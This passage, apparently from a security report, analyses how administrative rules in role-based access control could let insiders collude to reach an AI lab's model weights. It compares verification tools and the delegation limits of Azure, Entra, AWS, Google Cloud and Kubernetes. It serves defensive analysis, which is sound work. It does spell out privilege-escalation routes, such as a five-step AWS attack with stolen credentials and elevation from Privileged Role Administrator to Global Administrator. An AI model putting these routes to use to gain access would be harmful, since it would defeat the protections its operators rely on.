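All these numbers depend on URA97's assumption that nobody can use the rules to change who holds an administrative role. Sandhu and colleagues note that the chief security officer could delegate some control over administrative roles, but ARBAC97 doesn't provide for this.

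Suppose the example lab decides that appointing administrators is personnel work, and gives Ana one more rule:

can_assign(PeopleAdmin, Staff, {TeamAdmin, WeightAdmin})

Ana can now add any member of Staff to Ben's administrative role or Cleo's. Dan, who again starts with no roles, can get weight access with her help alone:

| Step | Who acts | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | R1 | Dan joins Staff |
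| 2 | Ana | New rule | Dan joins TeamAdmin |
| 3 | Ana | New rule | Dan joins WeightAdmin |
| 4 | Dan | R2 | Dan adds himself to Research |
| 5 | Dan | R3 | Dan adds himself to WeightRead |

The collusion number for Dan falls from three to one, because he started as an untrusted outsider and so doesn't count as an insider. A constraint that kept members of WeightAdmin out of WeightRead would block step 5. But Dan could still add another willing researcher, or Ana could appoint a different accomplice to WeightAdmin and have that person add Dan. If the new rule covered only TeamAdmin, Ana would still need Cleo, and the collusion number would be two.

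An administrator who can appoint administrators therefore has the reach of everyone they can appoint, and of anyone those people can appoint in turn. That reach covers every permission in the system only if the roles that the administrator and these appointees can fill together carry every permission. In the example lab they do, because Ana could already fill Staff and Audit, and through her appointees she can also fill Research and WeightRead.

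Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato, in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control*, call ARBAC97's assumption "separate administration". Policies without it are self-administered, because the same rules govern ordinary and administrative roles. Ferrara and colleagues consider separate administration increasingly unrealistic, since ordinary employees in many organisations control access to their own rooms and files and can share that control with others. SARBAC and UARBAC don't assume separate administration, so an AI lab that used one of them would have to include the appointment of administrators when calculating what insiders can reach.

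Self-administration makes it much harder to tell whose roles could affect a user's access. With separate administration, the set of administrators is fixed, so an analyst who wants to know whether Dan can join WeightRead needs to follow only Dan's roles. With self-administration, any employee might become an administrator and help him. Even an administrative role that looks harmless because it has no members might gain one later.

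Some of the administrators may be programs. Ferrara and colleagues point out that a user who gets help from a program is exploiting it, not colluding with it. For example, an AI lab might have a service account that adds people to Research whenever a ticket names them as project members. Anyone who can write a convincing ticket can then use that account's administrative power. A lab that counts the account as an insider should allow for the fact that it can't become suspicious of a request, as a human administrator might.

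Ferrara and colleagues also proved that if a policy has m administrative roles and someone can reach a given role, then some route to it changes the roles of at most m + 1 people. These are the person who reaches the role and at most one helper for each administrative role. The example lab has three administrative roles, so at most four people's roles have to change, whether it employs 50 people or 5,000. The limit doesn't apply to the number of people who must collude, because it leaves out administrators who act but keep the same roles throughout.

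### The reach of the chief security officer

The calculations for the example lab treat Sofia as trusted, so they assume she starts no changes. If the lab counted her as an insider with her powers, the collusion number for weight access would be one, whatever the rules for everyone else.

Leaving the trusted group empty doesn't solve this. In the 2005 bank example, Jha and colleagues trust nobody, and three administrators must still collude, but the analysis treats the rules as fixed. Whoever wrote the bank's rules can presumably change them, and the calculation leaves that person out. The rule writer could, for example, let the loans administrator appoint cashiers, and then fewer administrators would need to collude.

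A lab could write further rules about who may change the rules, but somebody would have to control those too. Li and Tripunitara accept that an organisation can't eliminate the need to trust people, and aim to make clear how far that trust extends. A lab can rely less on Sofia by requiring a second person to approve her changes, although two people acting together could still do what she can now do alone.

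Until it does so, the lab is relying on the security of Sofia's account as well as on her honesty.

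## Checking a set of administrative rules by computer

The example lab has only four rules, so anyone can work out its collusion numbers by hand. *Cree*, by Shahen, Niu and Tripunitara, cites a financial company with 1,363 roles and 8,885 administrative rules. An organisation of that size needs a program to find out who could get which role. How hard this is to compute depends mainly on whether holding one role can stop a person from getting another.

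### Adding roles until nothing changes

In the easy case, the rules have only positive conditions, such as "in Research", and there are no exclusion constraints. An extra role then never disqualifies anyone, so there is no reason to take one away. Jha and colleagues give a simple procedure:

1. Start with the roles the user has now.
2. Go through every can_assign rule that an untrusted person or a colluding insider can use. If the user's roles meet its condition, add the role it assigns.
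3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass adds nothing.

The result is called a fixed point, and it contains every role the user could ever get. Suppose the example lab drops the test ¬Audit from R3, and Ana, Ben and Cleo all collude. Dan starts with no roles, and the program happens to try the rules in the least helpful order:

| Pass | R3 (needs Research) | R2 (needs Staff) | R1 (no condition) | Dan's roles afterwards |
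|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not met | Not met | Adds Staff | Staff |
| 2 | Not met | Adds Research | Already held | Staff, Research |
| 3 | Adds WeightRead | Already held | Already held | Staff, Research, WeightRead |
| 4 | Already held | Already held | Already held | No change |

If the program checks the rules in the order R1, R2, R3, it finds all three roles in the first pass and stops after the second. The order affects the running time but not the answer. Each pass except the last adds at least one role, so m rules need at most m + 1 passes. For 8,885 rules, that is at most about 79 million tests, which a modern computer can do quickly. A faster method treats each rule as a logical implication, such as "WeightRead if Research", and takes time proportional to the total size of the rules.

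The program treats an administrator as trusted by leaving out the rules that only they can use. Without Cleo's rules, it stops at Staff and Research. To find the collusion number, Jha and colleagues repeat the check for every group of k insiders, treating the remaining insiders as trusted. The lab has only three pairs to try, but with 50 insiders there would be 19,600 groups of three.

The lab needs to do all this only once for each combination of roles that somebody holds, not for every employee. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato point out in *Security Analysis of Role-based Access Control through Program Verification* that the rules can't distinguish between two users with the same roles.

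### Why negative conditions make it hard

Suppose R3 again includes ¬Audit, and R4 lets Ana add members of Staff to Audit. If the program tries R4 before R3, it puts Dan in Audit, finds that he no longer qualifies under R3, and wrongly reports that he can never join WeightRead. If the program instead ignores ¬Audit when Dan is already in Audit and nobody can remove him, it wrongly reports that he can get weight access. This error is safer because it causes a false alarm instead of hiding a real route to access.

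An exact check must track which roles Dan holds at the same time. Four roles make 16 combinations. If Dan starts with no roles, R1 to R4 allow him to reach seven of them, including the one with both WeightRead and Audit. With the repaired R4, whose condition is Staff ∧ ¬WeightRead, he can reach six, and that combination is no longer among them. But each extra role doubles the number of combinations, so 50 roles make about 10¹⁵.

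Removals add to the difficulty because a user may have to lose one role to get another. Shahen (2016), in *Automated Safety Analysis of Administrative Temporal Role-Based Access Control (ATRBAC) Policies*, gives an example from a hospital. A director may make a surgeon a consulting physician only if the surgeon isn't also in the Doctor role. Bob is in both Surgeon and Doctor, so he doesn't qualify. But the director may also remove people from Doctor, so the director can remove Bob from that role and then appoint him. In larger systems, a user may have to gain and lose the same roles many times. Jha and colleagues show that the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the rules. If nobody can remove users from roles, getting a role never takes more steps than there are roles.

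Exclusion constraints make the problem hard for the same reason, since each has the same effect as negative tests in the rules for the roles it separates.

### How hard the problem is

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. A problem is polynomial if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, which usually makes it manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers generally believe they are harder than NP-complete problems.

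Jha and colleagues worked out where the question "can this user ever get this role?" falls under URA97:

| What the rules contain | Can administrators remove roles? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Positive conditions only, no exclusion constraints | Yes or no | Polynomial |
| No conditions at all, with or without exclusion constraints | Yes or no | Polynomial |
| Conditions, with negative tests or exclusion constraints | No | NP-complete |
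| Conditions, with negative tests or exclusion constraints | Yes | PSPACE-complete |

The second row covers Oracle's database, which sets no conditions on who may receive a role. In this case, the program removes the user from as many roles as the rules allow, then looks for one rule that assigns the role without breaking a constraint.

To prove the last row, Jha and colleagues use roles to simulate a computer. One role might mean that a memory cell contains a 1 and another that it contains a 0, with a constraint that stops a user from holding both. Removing one role and adding the other rewrites the cell. With enough such roles and rules, deciding whether a user can reach the target role is equivalent to deciding whether a program with limited memory will accept its input. The result describes the worst case, since no organisation would write such rules on purpose. The example lab's rules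 R1 to R4 are in the NP-complete class, but there are only 16 combinations, which anyone can check on paper.

The often-cited proofs that no algorithm can solve the problem concern models richer than ARBAC97. The model in Crampton's proof, for example, also allows arbitrary commands like those Harrison and colleagues studied.

### The experiments of 2005

Jha and colleagues also tested whether two existing programs, NuSMV and XSB, could answer the question for realistic rule sets. NuSMV is a model checker, which explores the states a system can reach and, if one breaks a stated property, produces the steps that lead there. XSB is a logic programming system, which derives new facts from known facts and rules.

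Before running either one, they pruned the rules in two ways. Forward pruning removes rules that nobody could use on the person in question. If Dan starts in Audit and no rule lets anyone remove him, R3 can never apply to him, so the program drops it and can answer immediately. Backward pruning starts from the target role and keeps only the rules that could help someone reach it. For WeightRead, those are the rules that assign WeightRead, Research or Staff, and any rule that removes people from Audit. It drops R4 because joining Audit can't help Dan get weight access.

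They timed seven rule sets on a computer with a 3 GHz Pentium 4 processor and 512 MB of memory. These are the results for five of them after pruning:

| Rule set | Roles | Rules | Rules left after pruning | XSB | NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 16 | 40 | 29 | 0.05 s | 0.13 s |
| Random | 100 | 250 | 20 | 0.55 s | 0.94 s |
| Random | 40 | 92 | 27 | 5.70 s | 1.27 s |
| Random | 30 | 88 | 37 | 19.94 s | 5.44 s |
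| Random | 25 | 79 | 57 | Out of memory | 72.94 s |

The set with the most roles was among the quickest, because pruning left only 20 of its 250 rules. Without pruning, neither NuSMV nor XSB could solve it, and NuSMV was still running after 30 minutes. The random set with the fewest roles took longest, because most of its rules were relevant. XSB's running time grew with the number of states the user could reach, so it was faster than NuSMV on easy sets, but it used much more memory. On the last set it ran out of memory after 29 minutes according to the 2005 report, or 17 according to the later version.

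Jha and colleagues concluded that the method would probably work for large organisations, because only a small part of the rules should matter to any one question. Their tests support this only weakly. The largest rule set had 100 roles, and in the random sets the target role was never more than six steps away. Only the two handwritten sets, which needed 15 and 22 steps, required a deep search.

### Proving safety and finding errors

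Later tools handle larger rule sets by allowing one of two errors, either missing a real route to a role or reporting one that doesn't exist. Ferrara and colleagues built VAC to prove that nobody can reach a role. It tracks only the combinations of roles that the rules mention and counts the users in each. It translates the rules into a computer program and runs an existing program analyser on it. The translated program can reach every state that the rules allow, and possibly some that they don't. VAC is therefore right when it finds a role unreachable, but it may report a route that doesn't exist.

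| Test set | Roles | Rules | Time to prove the policy safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 12 | 24 | 0.3 s |
| University | 32 | 132 | 0.6 to 0.8 s |
| Bank with one branch | 34 | 593 | 51 s |
| Bank with four branches | 136 | 2,372 | 13 min 27 s |

VAC proved, for example, that patients in the hospital can't get the privileges of their own primary doctor. Pruning helped with the hospital and the university but not with the bank, where every role and rule was relevant. Checking four times as many rules for the bank took about 16 times as long, so a much larger bank of this kind would have been hard to check on the same machine.

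Mohawk, a tool by Jayaraman and colleagues, is better suited to finding errors. It starts with a small part of the rules and looks for a route to the forbidden role. Any route it finds is real, because adding the other rules back can't block it. If it finds none, it adds more rules and tries again. Shahen reports that Mohawk can handle tens of thousands of roles and hundreds of thousands of rules. Shahen and colleagues later used the same technique and explained that it saves time only if the policy is unsafe, because with a safe policy the tool has to work up to the full set of relevant rules. An organisation could therefore use Mohawk to look for mistakes and then VAC to confirm that none remain.

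Armando and Ranise (2010) point out in *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies* that many methods assume a fixed number of users and roles. A company that proves something for 1,000 users and 150 roles has to redo the proof if it hires one more person. Their method works for any number of users and roles, but permits only a restricted form of negative condition. VAC also allows any number of users. The problem matters less under ARBAC97, where following one ordinary user is enough.

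### Rules with time limits and attributes

An AI developer may want to allow access to model weights only at certain hours. Such rules set a time range for every assignment and for the administrator's power to make it. They may also require a role to be switched on before anyone can use it for administration.

In Shahen and colleagues' extension of the hospital example, someone must first enable the director role between 6 and 8 in the morning. Between 8 and 9, the director can remove Bob from his physician role for the morning and make him a consulting physician until noon. No rule assigns the consulting role for the afternoon, so Bob can never hold it then, but this is hard to see at a glance even with only three rules.

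Time limits leave the problem PSPACE-complete, so they don't put it in a harder class. Shahen and colleagues built a tool called Cree, which translates such rules for NuSMV, and compared it with five earlier tools:

- On random rule sets, Cree was within half a second of three of the others, and almost six seconds faster than Mohawk+T, their own previous tool, on the larger sets.
- On a second group of policies, most of the tools, including Cree, finished within a second.
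- On a third group, Cree was fastest or tied for fastest, except on one hospital policy, where it was the slowest.

The random sets were a weak test because Cree solved almost all of them without the model checker, using quick preliminary checks such as whether any rule assigns the target role. The other two groups were ordinary policies to which researchers had added time limits at random. These tests don't show how the tools would perform on time limits that a company had written for its own needs.

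Many organisations now decide access by attributes, such as a person's team or status, and let people inherit attributes from groups. *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (Gupta and Sandhu, 2021) shows that the reachability problem for such systems is also PSPACE-complete in general, though polynomial in some restricted cases. In its example, an administrator may give graduate students access to room 1.02 only if they have no access to room 2.01. A student joins a group that confers graduate status and gets access to room 1.02. Another administrator then grants access to room 2.01 to a second group, from which the student's group inherits. The student now has access to both rooms, although nobody has changed the student's own record since the first grant. If an AI lab grants access to model weights through teams, a check has to include changes to the teams as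 well as to their members.

### Cloud identity systems

Most of this theory predates large cloud platforms, where identity rules are much more varied. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a policy can allow or deny an action, and can apply to a person, a role, a stored file or a whole organisation. Amazon's tool Zelkova can determine whether the public can read a store of data. But *Leveraging AI Planning For Detecting Cloud Security Vulnerabilities* (2024) criticises such tools for analysing only the current state. A lab can use them to find out who has access to its weights today, but not who could get it through a series of changes.

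Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, look for such series. In their example, only roles in department 1 may read a classified data store. An administrator in department 2 may create and edit roles in that department, but may not edit their own. An attacker who has stolen this administrator's credentials can still read the data in five steps:

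1. Create a new role in department 2.
2. Give it full power over data storage.
3. Start acting as that role.
4. Delete the policy that protects the classified store.
5. Read the data.

The administrator's own permissions look limited, so a scan for obviously dangerous settings might miss the problem. The model checker found attacks of up to five steps in under a minute, in accounts with hundreds of resources. Shevrin and Margalit note that an attacker may have to give up some permissions to gain others, because a new policy can contain both grants and denials. A check that only adds permissions until nothing changes is therefore not always exact in AWS.

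Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, focused on covering more kinds of attack. They reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and extracted 219 patterns by which permissions can pass from one user, group, role or service to another. These include joining a group, resetting someone's password and changing the code that a service runs. Their tool builds a graph of these connections and passes permissions along the open ones until nothing changes, much as the simple procedure does with roles. It then looks for permissions that would let an attacker open more connections.

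Hu and Khurshid compared four earlier detectors and found that none fully covered even one of their five categories of attack. Shevrin and Margalit's model omitted one category entirely. TAC found every attack that the other tools missed, including some in real companies' systems. The comparison favours TAC somewhat, because Hu and Khurshid defined the categories and built the main test set. But the older tools do have gaps, and Pacu, for example, recognises only 21 patterns.

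A second version of TAC works with incomplete information. The customer chooses what to disclose and may decline to answer the tool's questions about individual permissions. An AI developer could use something similar to get an outside check without fully revealing how it protects its weights. A clean result would be weaker evidence, since a route to the weights could run through the part the developer kept secret.

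*Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) aims to make checking faster by representing policies as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two points. For 1,000 users, it estimates about 10,000 operations, compared with a billion for attribute-based policies. These numbers come from theoretical bounds, not from timing a real system. The paper's example is a simulated AWS organisation with 250 users and 45 roles.

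Researchers have also begun to use language models, mostly for tasks that support the check. Hu and Khurshid used one to generate 2,500 test cases, because the only public set had 31, and people then validated every configuration. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether language models can write correct policies and whether more structured prompts help, and it uses a separate method to verify the results. An AI lab that let a model draft its administrative rules would also need to verify them separately, because a rule that looks reasonable can still combine with others to give someone access they shouldn't have.

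### What a clean result leaves out

If an exact check finds that Dan can't get weight access, no sequence of actions in the model gives it to him, provided the people the lab trusts do nothing. This guarantee is much stronger than a reviewer's opinion that the rules look safe, but it holds only for the actions, starting data and rules the lab put into the model.

Missing actions are probably the most serious gap. Jha and colleagues analyze changes to who holds a role, and assume that only trusted people change what a role permits. If Ben can attach "read checkpoints" to Research, their check would still report that Dan needs Cleo. Shevrin and Margalit acknowledge that their model can't find exploits that nobody has added to it, including undiscovered ones. The model also leaves out network protections, so some of the attacks it reports might fail in practice.

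The lab also has to check whether Dan can get permission to read the weights, not only whether he can join WeightRead. Jha and colleagues show how to do this with the same tools. The analyst works out which combinations of roles would give Dan the permission, then adds an imaginary role that anyone with such a combination may join. If Dan can reach the imaginary role, he can get the permission. The same method tests whether he could be in WeightRead and Audit at the same time.

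Errors in the data can be just as misleading. Suppose the lab's export lists Dan with no roles, but an administrator added him to Research that morning. The check would report that three insiders must collude, when Cleo alone is enough. An export that omits service accounts, or lists one person's two accounts as two people, would cause similar mistakes.

A result applies only to the rules as they stood when the program ran. Even a new can_revoke rule can open a route, so a lab should run the check on every proposed rule change before it takes effect, and whenever the starting data changes. Someone other than the person proposing the change should control the program and its inputs, because anyone who can edit them can make the check pass.

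## Limits on granting access in cloud, cluster and ML platforms

An AI developer probably keeps its weights in systems that other organisations designed, such as a cloud provider's storage or a cluster run with Kubernetes, an open-source system that manages programs across many machines. None of them uses ARBAC97's rules directly, but each has some way to limit a person who can grant access. The systems differ in who may grant roles, which roles they may grant, who may receive them, and whether grantors must already hold what they grant.

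### Conditions on role assignment in Azure

In Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, a role assignment gives a role to a user, a group or a service principal (an application's own identity). The assignment applies within a scope, such as a subscription, which contains a set of the customer's resources. Microsoft's *Delegate Azure access management to others* describes two ways to let someone else assign roles. The older way is to make them an Owner or a User Access Administrator. That person can then assign any role within their scope, even Owner, to anyone, including themselves. In the example lab, they could give weight access even to a new hire like Dan without involving Ana, Ben or Cleo.

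The more limited way is to make someone a Role Based Access Control Administrator and attach a condition. In Microsoft's example, Alice lets Dara assign only the roles Backup Contributor and Backup Reader, and only to the Marketing and Sales groups. Azure rejects any other assignment Dara attempts. A condition can restrict which roles someone may assign and which types of recipient or individual recipients may receive them, and can set different limits for adding and removing assignments.

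Grantors don't need to hold the roles they grant. Microsoft's Role Based Access Control Administrator role includes no permissions on stored data, so Cleo could give others access to the checkpoints without being able to read them herself. This resembles ARBAC97's separation of administrative and ordinary permissions. But unless the condition also restricts recipients, she could give herself the same access. Self-assignment is sometimes intended. One of Microsoft's sample conditions lets a developer assign login roles only to their own account, so that they can use a virtual machine they have just created.

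A condition that names the Marketing group lets Dara assign the role to the group itself but not to any of its members. If the example lab wrote a condition that named its pretraining group, Cleo could give WeightRead to the whole team at once but not to one person in it. Whoever managed the group would then decide who could read the weights. Under ARBAC02, Cleo instead picks individuals from the user pool @Pretraining. To allow this in Azure, the lab would have to list each eligible person in the condition and update the list as the team changed.

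Conditions that list forbidden roles can become outdated when new roles are created. Microsoft gives an example that lets a delegate assign every role except the three that can assign roles, and warns that it wouldn't cover a new role with the same power. The delegate could assign that new role to an accomplice, who could then assign any role. A list of permitted roles avoids this problem because it excludes new roles until somebody adds them.

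Adding and removing also need separate conditions. If a lab restricts only adding, its delegate can remove anyone from any role within the scope. Unrestricted removal is less dangerous in Azure than in the example lab, where removing Dan from Audit could make him eligible for WeightRead. Azure's conditions don't test which roles a recipient already holds, so a removal never makes anyone eligible for another role. A delegate could still remove auditors' access to the logs.

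### Top administrators in Microsoft Entra

Entra ID is the Microsoft service that manages an organisation's accounts, groups and administrators. Microsoft's *Privileged Role Administrator* (2026) describes a role whose holder can assign every Entra role, including Global Administrator, to themselves or anyone else. The role doesn't include creating or updating users, but its holder can take another role that does.

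Entra roles don't give access to Azure resources, nor Azure roles to Entra, but a Global Administrator can cross that boundary. According to Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups*, one setting makes a Global Administrator a User Access Administrator for every Azure subscription in the organisation's directory. A Privileged Role Administrator can therefore reach weights stored in Azure without anyone's help, by first becoming a Global Administrator. Cleo's condition doesn't affect this route, however carefully the lab words it. The lab can require someone else's approval before such a role takes effect, but a Privileged Role Administrator also manages the service that enforces the approval.

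The setting stays on after an administrator loses the role that made it available. If Ana becomes a Global Administrator for one afternoon and turns it on, she keeps control over role assignments in Azure until she or someone else removes that access. Azure records the change in its Directory Activity logs instead of the standard activity logs, so a reviewer has to know to check there. Microsoft advises organisations to have fewer than five Global Administrators and fewer than ten privileged role assignments in total.

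Entra can also give a role to a group, which lets people who manage the group's members grant the role. If an ordinary group held the User Administrator role, anyone able to edit the group could give themselves the role by joining. Microsoft therefore lets groups hold these roles only if they are role-assignable, and an organisation has to create such groups for the purpose. Nobody can convert an existing group, place another group inside a role-assignable one or let an automatic rule choose its members. The ban on automatic rules avoids the weakness of ARBAC02's units, which depend on the personnel records. Privileged Role Administrators manage the members by default, but they can appoint group owners to do so.

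Microsoft Entra places further limits on AI agents. It gives them their own kind of identity, which can't be a Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator, hold a custom Entra role, or join a role-assignable group. Microsoft reasons that many administrative powers were designed for careful humans, while an agent can act quickly and unpredictably. ARBAC97 doesn't distinguish between people and agents. Entra's limits mainly keep agents from managing other people's access. An agent can still hold Azure roles on particular resources, so a lab could give one permission to read the checkpoints.

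### Permissions boundaries in AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) grants permissions through policies, which administrators attach to users and roles. When AWS introduced permissions boundaries, it explained in *Delegate permission management to developers by using IAM permissions boundaries* that without a boundary, a developer who could manage permissions might attach a full administrator policy and gain control of the whole account.

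A boundary sets the most that a user or role may do, but grants nothing itself. An organisation can add service control policies, which apply to whole accounts. As AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* explains, a request usually has to pass all three tests:

effective(u) = attached(u) ∩ boundary(u) ∩ organisation(u)

Here attached(u) is what u's own policies allow, boundary(u) is what the boundary allows, and organisation(u) is what the service control policies allow. An explicit denial in any of them overrides every permission. In one of AWS's examples, Shirley's boundary covers three services and her only policy lets her create users. The boundary doesn't allow creating users, so she can't do anything.

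A longer example shows how boundaries limit someone who grants access. María asks Zhang to create user accounts for a company. She writes a boundary for new users that denies them access to the company's log storage and stops them from managing other users. Zhang may create a user, or attach policies to one, only if the user has this boundary, and he can't edit or remove it. When he forgets to include it for a new colleague, Nikhil, AWS refuses to create the account.

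Zhang can still create a user with access he doesn't have. His own boundary excludes Amazon's S3 storage, but Nikhil, the user he creates, gets permission to read it. AWS points out that María is in effect trusting Zhang with that storage. The boundary he must give new accounts, not his own permissions, therefore limits what he can reach through them. Such a boundary might have stopped the five-step attack that Shevrin and Margalit modelled. If it had denied every action on the classified store, the administrator's new role could not have deleted the policy protecting that store.

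Existing accounts are a weak point in the example. Zhang may reset passwords and create access keys for every user except María, so that he can help people who can't sign in. If a researcher already has access to model weights, Zhang could sign in as that researcher, and the boundary for new users wouldn't stop him. A lab that copied the example would need to block him from resetting passwords or creating keys for anyone with weight access or any other administrator.

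Policies attached to a resource can also grant access that a boundary doesn't allow. In AWS's example, the policy on a stored secret names Nikhil as a permitted reader. He can then read the secret because his boundary omits secrets but doesn't explicitly deny access to them. The same method fails for the log storage, which his boundary explicitly denies. A lab should therefore explicitly deny access to the checkpoint storage in the boundary of anyone who must never read it. A role's boundary limits what a resource's policy grants to the role, but not what the policy grants directly to a session of that role.

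Service control policies are harder for an account's administrators to avoid, because they limit every request that anyone in the account makes. A lab could use one to deny all access to the checkpoints except through a single role. The account's administrators could not override it, though the people who manage policies for the whole organisation could.

Permissions boundaries also help when grants outlast the grantor's authority, a problem that ARBAC97 accepts. AWS's *Understanding permissions* describes a form of temporary access whose holder may create roles that remain after the access ends. Boundaries limit those roles, so someone with an hour's access can't leave behind a role with unlimited permissions.

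### Lists of grantable roles in Google Cloud

In Google Cloud, an allow policy on a project or other resource lists who holds which roles. Anyone who can set this policy can grant access. Google Cloud's *Set limits on granting roles* shows how to attach a condition that lists up to ten roles a person may grant and revoke. For example, a condition could let Noam grant and revoke two roles for a web application service but no others, even if he doesn't hold those two roles himself.

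The same list covers granting and revoking, so a lab that used only this condition could not let Cleo grant only one role but revoke five. Noam can also change or delete the conditions on other people's grants of the listed roles. If a lab gave Dan weight access with an expiry date, an administrator in Noam's position could remove the date.

The list must exclude any role that can change allow policies, because the administrator could use it to gain the power to grant everything. It must also exclude any custom role whose permissions the administrator can edit. Ben could bypass Cleo in the example lab because he could both grant a role and edit its permissions.

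Google Cloud also partly solves the problem of administrators who appoint other administrators. In its example, Lila should be able to grant only the Compute Admin role and to choose others who may do the same. If she could grant the administrative role, she could remove the condition that limits her own assignment and then grant any role. Google Cloud therefore gives the conditional role to a group and makes Lila the group's manager. She can add administrators, but none of them can grant more than she can. If Cleo managed such a group for WeightRead, her appointees would give an outsider more people to approach, but they could not grant any access that she could not.

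The condition doesn't limit who can receive a role, but organisation-wide policies partly do. Google Cloud's domain restricted sharing lets only members of listed domains or organisations receive roles, and a newer version accepts a list of individual recipients. This works like a user pool that every administrator shares. It excludes outsiders, but because it applies to all roles, it can't reserve WeightRead for the pretraining team.

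Other organisation policies can stop anyone from granting a particular role, such as Owner. According to Google Cloud's *Use custom organization policies for allow policies*, Google Cloud writes no audit log entry when such a policy blocks a change to the organisation's own allow policy. A record of failed attempts, which Sandhu and Bhamidipati's Oracle system kept, helps a reviewer notice someone testing the limits.

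### The Kubernetes rule against granting more than one holds

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, small units that it places on the cluster's machines. It divides a cluster into namespaces, and a role can apply to one namespace or to the whole cluster. An administrator assigns a role by creating a role binding, which names users, groups or service accounts.

Kubernetes stops people from granting more than they hold. Besides permission to create bindings, an administrator a needs to pass this test before assigning role r in scope n:

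permissions(r) ⊆ held(a, n), or a has "bind" for r

The set held(a, n) contains the permissions that a already has in that scope. Similarly, to edit a role, the administrator must hold every permission the role will contain or have a permission called "escalate".

If nobody has "bind", "escalate" or the super-user role, this rule ensures that each grant passes on only permissions the grantor already has. Colluding insiders therefore can't use grants to reach a permission that none of them started with. ARBAC97 doesn't guarantee this, since Cleo can give out WeightRead without ever having had it.

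The drawback is that grantors must be able to use whatever they administer. To manage weight access under the basic rule, Cleo would need that access herself, as she would with Oracle's admin option. A lab trying to reduce the number of people who can read its weights would still have to let these administrators read them.

The "bind" exception avoids this by letting a user assign a role without holding its permissions. Kubernetes' example allows this for three named roles in one namespace. The lab could let Cleo bind only WeightRead, but the rule would not stop her from granting it to herself. If the administrator who wrote her permission left out the list of role names, she could bind any role. "Escalate" is broader, because its holder can put any permission into a role they are allowed to edit.

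Someone must also break the rule to create the first administrators. Kubernetes uses a built-in group, system:masters, for this. Its *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that members of the group bypass every permission check, and that removing role bindings doesn't take this power away. The group resembles ARBAC97's chief security officer, except that a list of role bindings can't show all its members.

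### How these controls compare with ARBAC97

| System | Who may grant | Which roles | To whom | Must grantors hold what they grant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Owners, User Access Administrators and Role Based Access Control Administrators | Any, unless a condition limits them | Anyone, unless a condition limits recipients | No |
| Entra | Privileged Role Administrators; owners of role-assignable groups | Any Entra role; for group owners, the group's roles | People, applications and, for some roles, AI agents | No |
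| AWS | Anyone who may edit other users' policies | Any policy, up to the limit of the recipient's boundary | Anyone, or only users with a required boundary | No |
| Google Cloud | Anyone who may set an allow policy | Any, or up to ten listed roles | Anyone, unless an organisation policy limits recipients | No |
| Kubernetes | Anyone who may create role bindings | Roles whose permissions they hold, or that they may "bind" | Anyone | Yes, unless they have "bind" |

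Most parts of ARBAC97 have at least an approximate counterpart:

| Part of ARBAC97 | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|
| Role range in can_assign | Lists of roles in Azure and Google Cloud; "bind" for named roles in Kubernetes |
| Prerequisite condition | Azure's limits on recipients; the boundary that AWS can require |
| can_revoke | Azure's separate condition for removals |
| can_assignp | Kubernetes' rule for editing roles |
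| can_modify | Labels that combine roles in Kubernetes |
| Standing exclusion constraint | None among these controls |

The labels in the fifth row let a cluster administrator add permissions to the built-in roles "admin", "edit" and "view". The administrator creates another role with the right label, and Kubernetes merges that role's permissions into the built-in role. Everyone who holds "view" can gain a permission this way without any change to a binding. Adding an edge to a role hierarchy has the same effect.

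None of these controls can express R3's condition Research ∧ ¬Audit, because none checks which roles a recipient already holds. AWS comes closest, since Zhang can attach policies only to users with a particular boundary, but the boundary doesn't show which other roles those users hold. To keep auditors from accessing the weights, a lab would have to check for the conflict outside these controls or, in AWS, explicitly deny auditors access to the checkpoints.

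ARBAC97 has no equivalent of a permissions boundary, which limits what a recipient can do after a grant. It instead limits which permissions an administrator may attach to a role. A boundary is therefore more useful against mistakes. If Ben attached "read checkpoints" to the wrong role, a boundary that denied access to the checkpoints would still stop the role's members from reading them.

### Grants inside ML platforms

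Machine learning platforms add another place where someone can grant access. A company can register a checkpoint on Hugging Face or Databricks, for example, as well as keeping it in cloud storage. If the platform has its own members and roles, a limit on Cleo in Azure or AWS doesn't limit the platform's administrator. Ben could be unable to grant WeightRead but still able to share the registered copy with Dan.

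The platform's list of a model's users may also be incomplete. If the platform stores its files in the lab's cloud account, people who can read that storage may be able to copy the weights without being on the list. The lab would need to apply the same limits to both the platform and the storage, or let only the platform's service account read the storage and control that account closely.

### Access that role assignments don't show

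Even within one system, a list of role assignments shows only part of who can get access. Let A₀ be the accounts and groups that the list shows with weight access. Say that x controls y if x can sign in as y, change y's credentials, run code as y or, when y is a group, change its members. The lab can then extend the list in steps:

Aᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ ∪ { x : x controls some y in Aᵢ }

The procedure stops when a step adds nobody. It works like the procedure for finding every role a user can reach. Hu and Khurshid's TAC follows such connections in AWS.

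Suppose the lab's list contains 20 researchers, in one group, and one service account for training. Two other people own the group, six help desk staff can reset the researchers' passwords, and nine engineers can change the code that runs under the service account. If nobody appears twice, the 20 researchers and these 17 others make 37 people who can get access in at most one step. A second step adds anyone who can take over one of those 17 people's accounts.

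The owner of a group can usually decide who belongs to it. Microsoft lists group owners among the people whose accounts can lead to sensitive information elsewhere, because membership of their groups may grant access to it. The protections on role-assignable groups don't apply to ordinary ones. Microsoft's example of someone who could add themselves to an unprotected group is an Exchange administrator, who manages an organization's email. Entra also allows AI agents to hold that role, so a lab that grants access to weights through an ordinary group should check whether an agent can edit the group.

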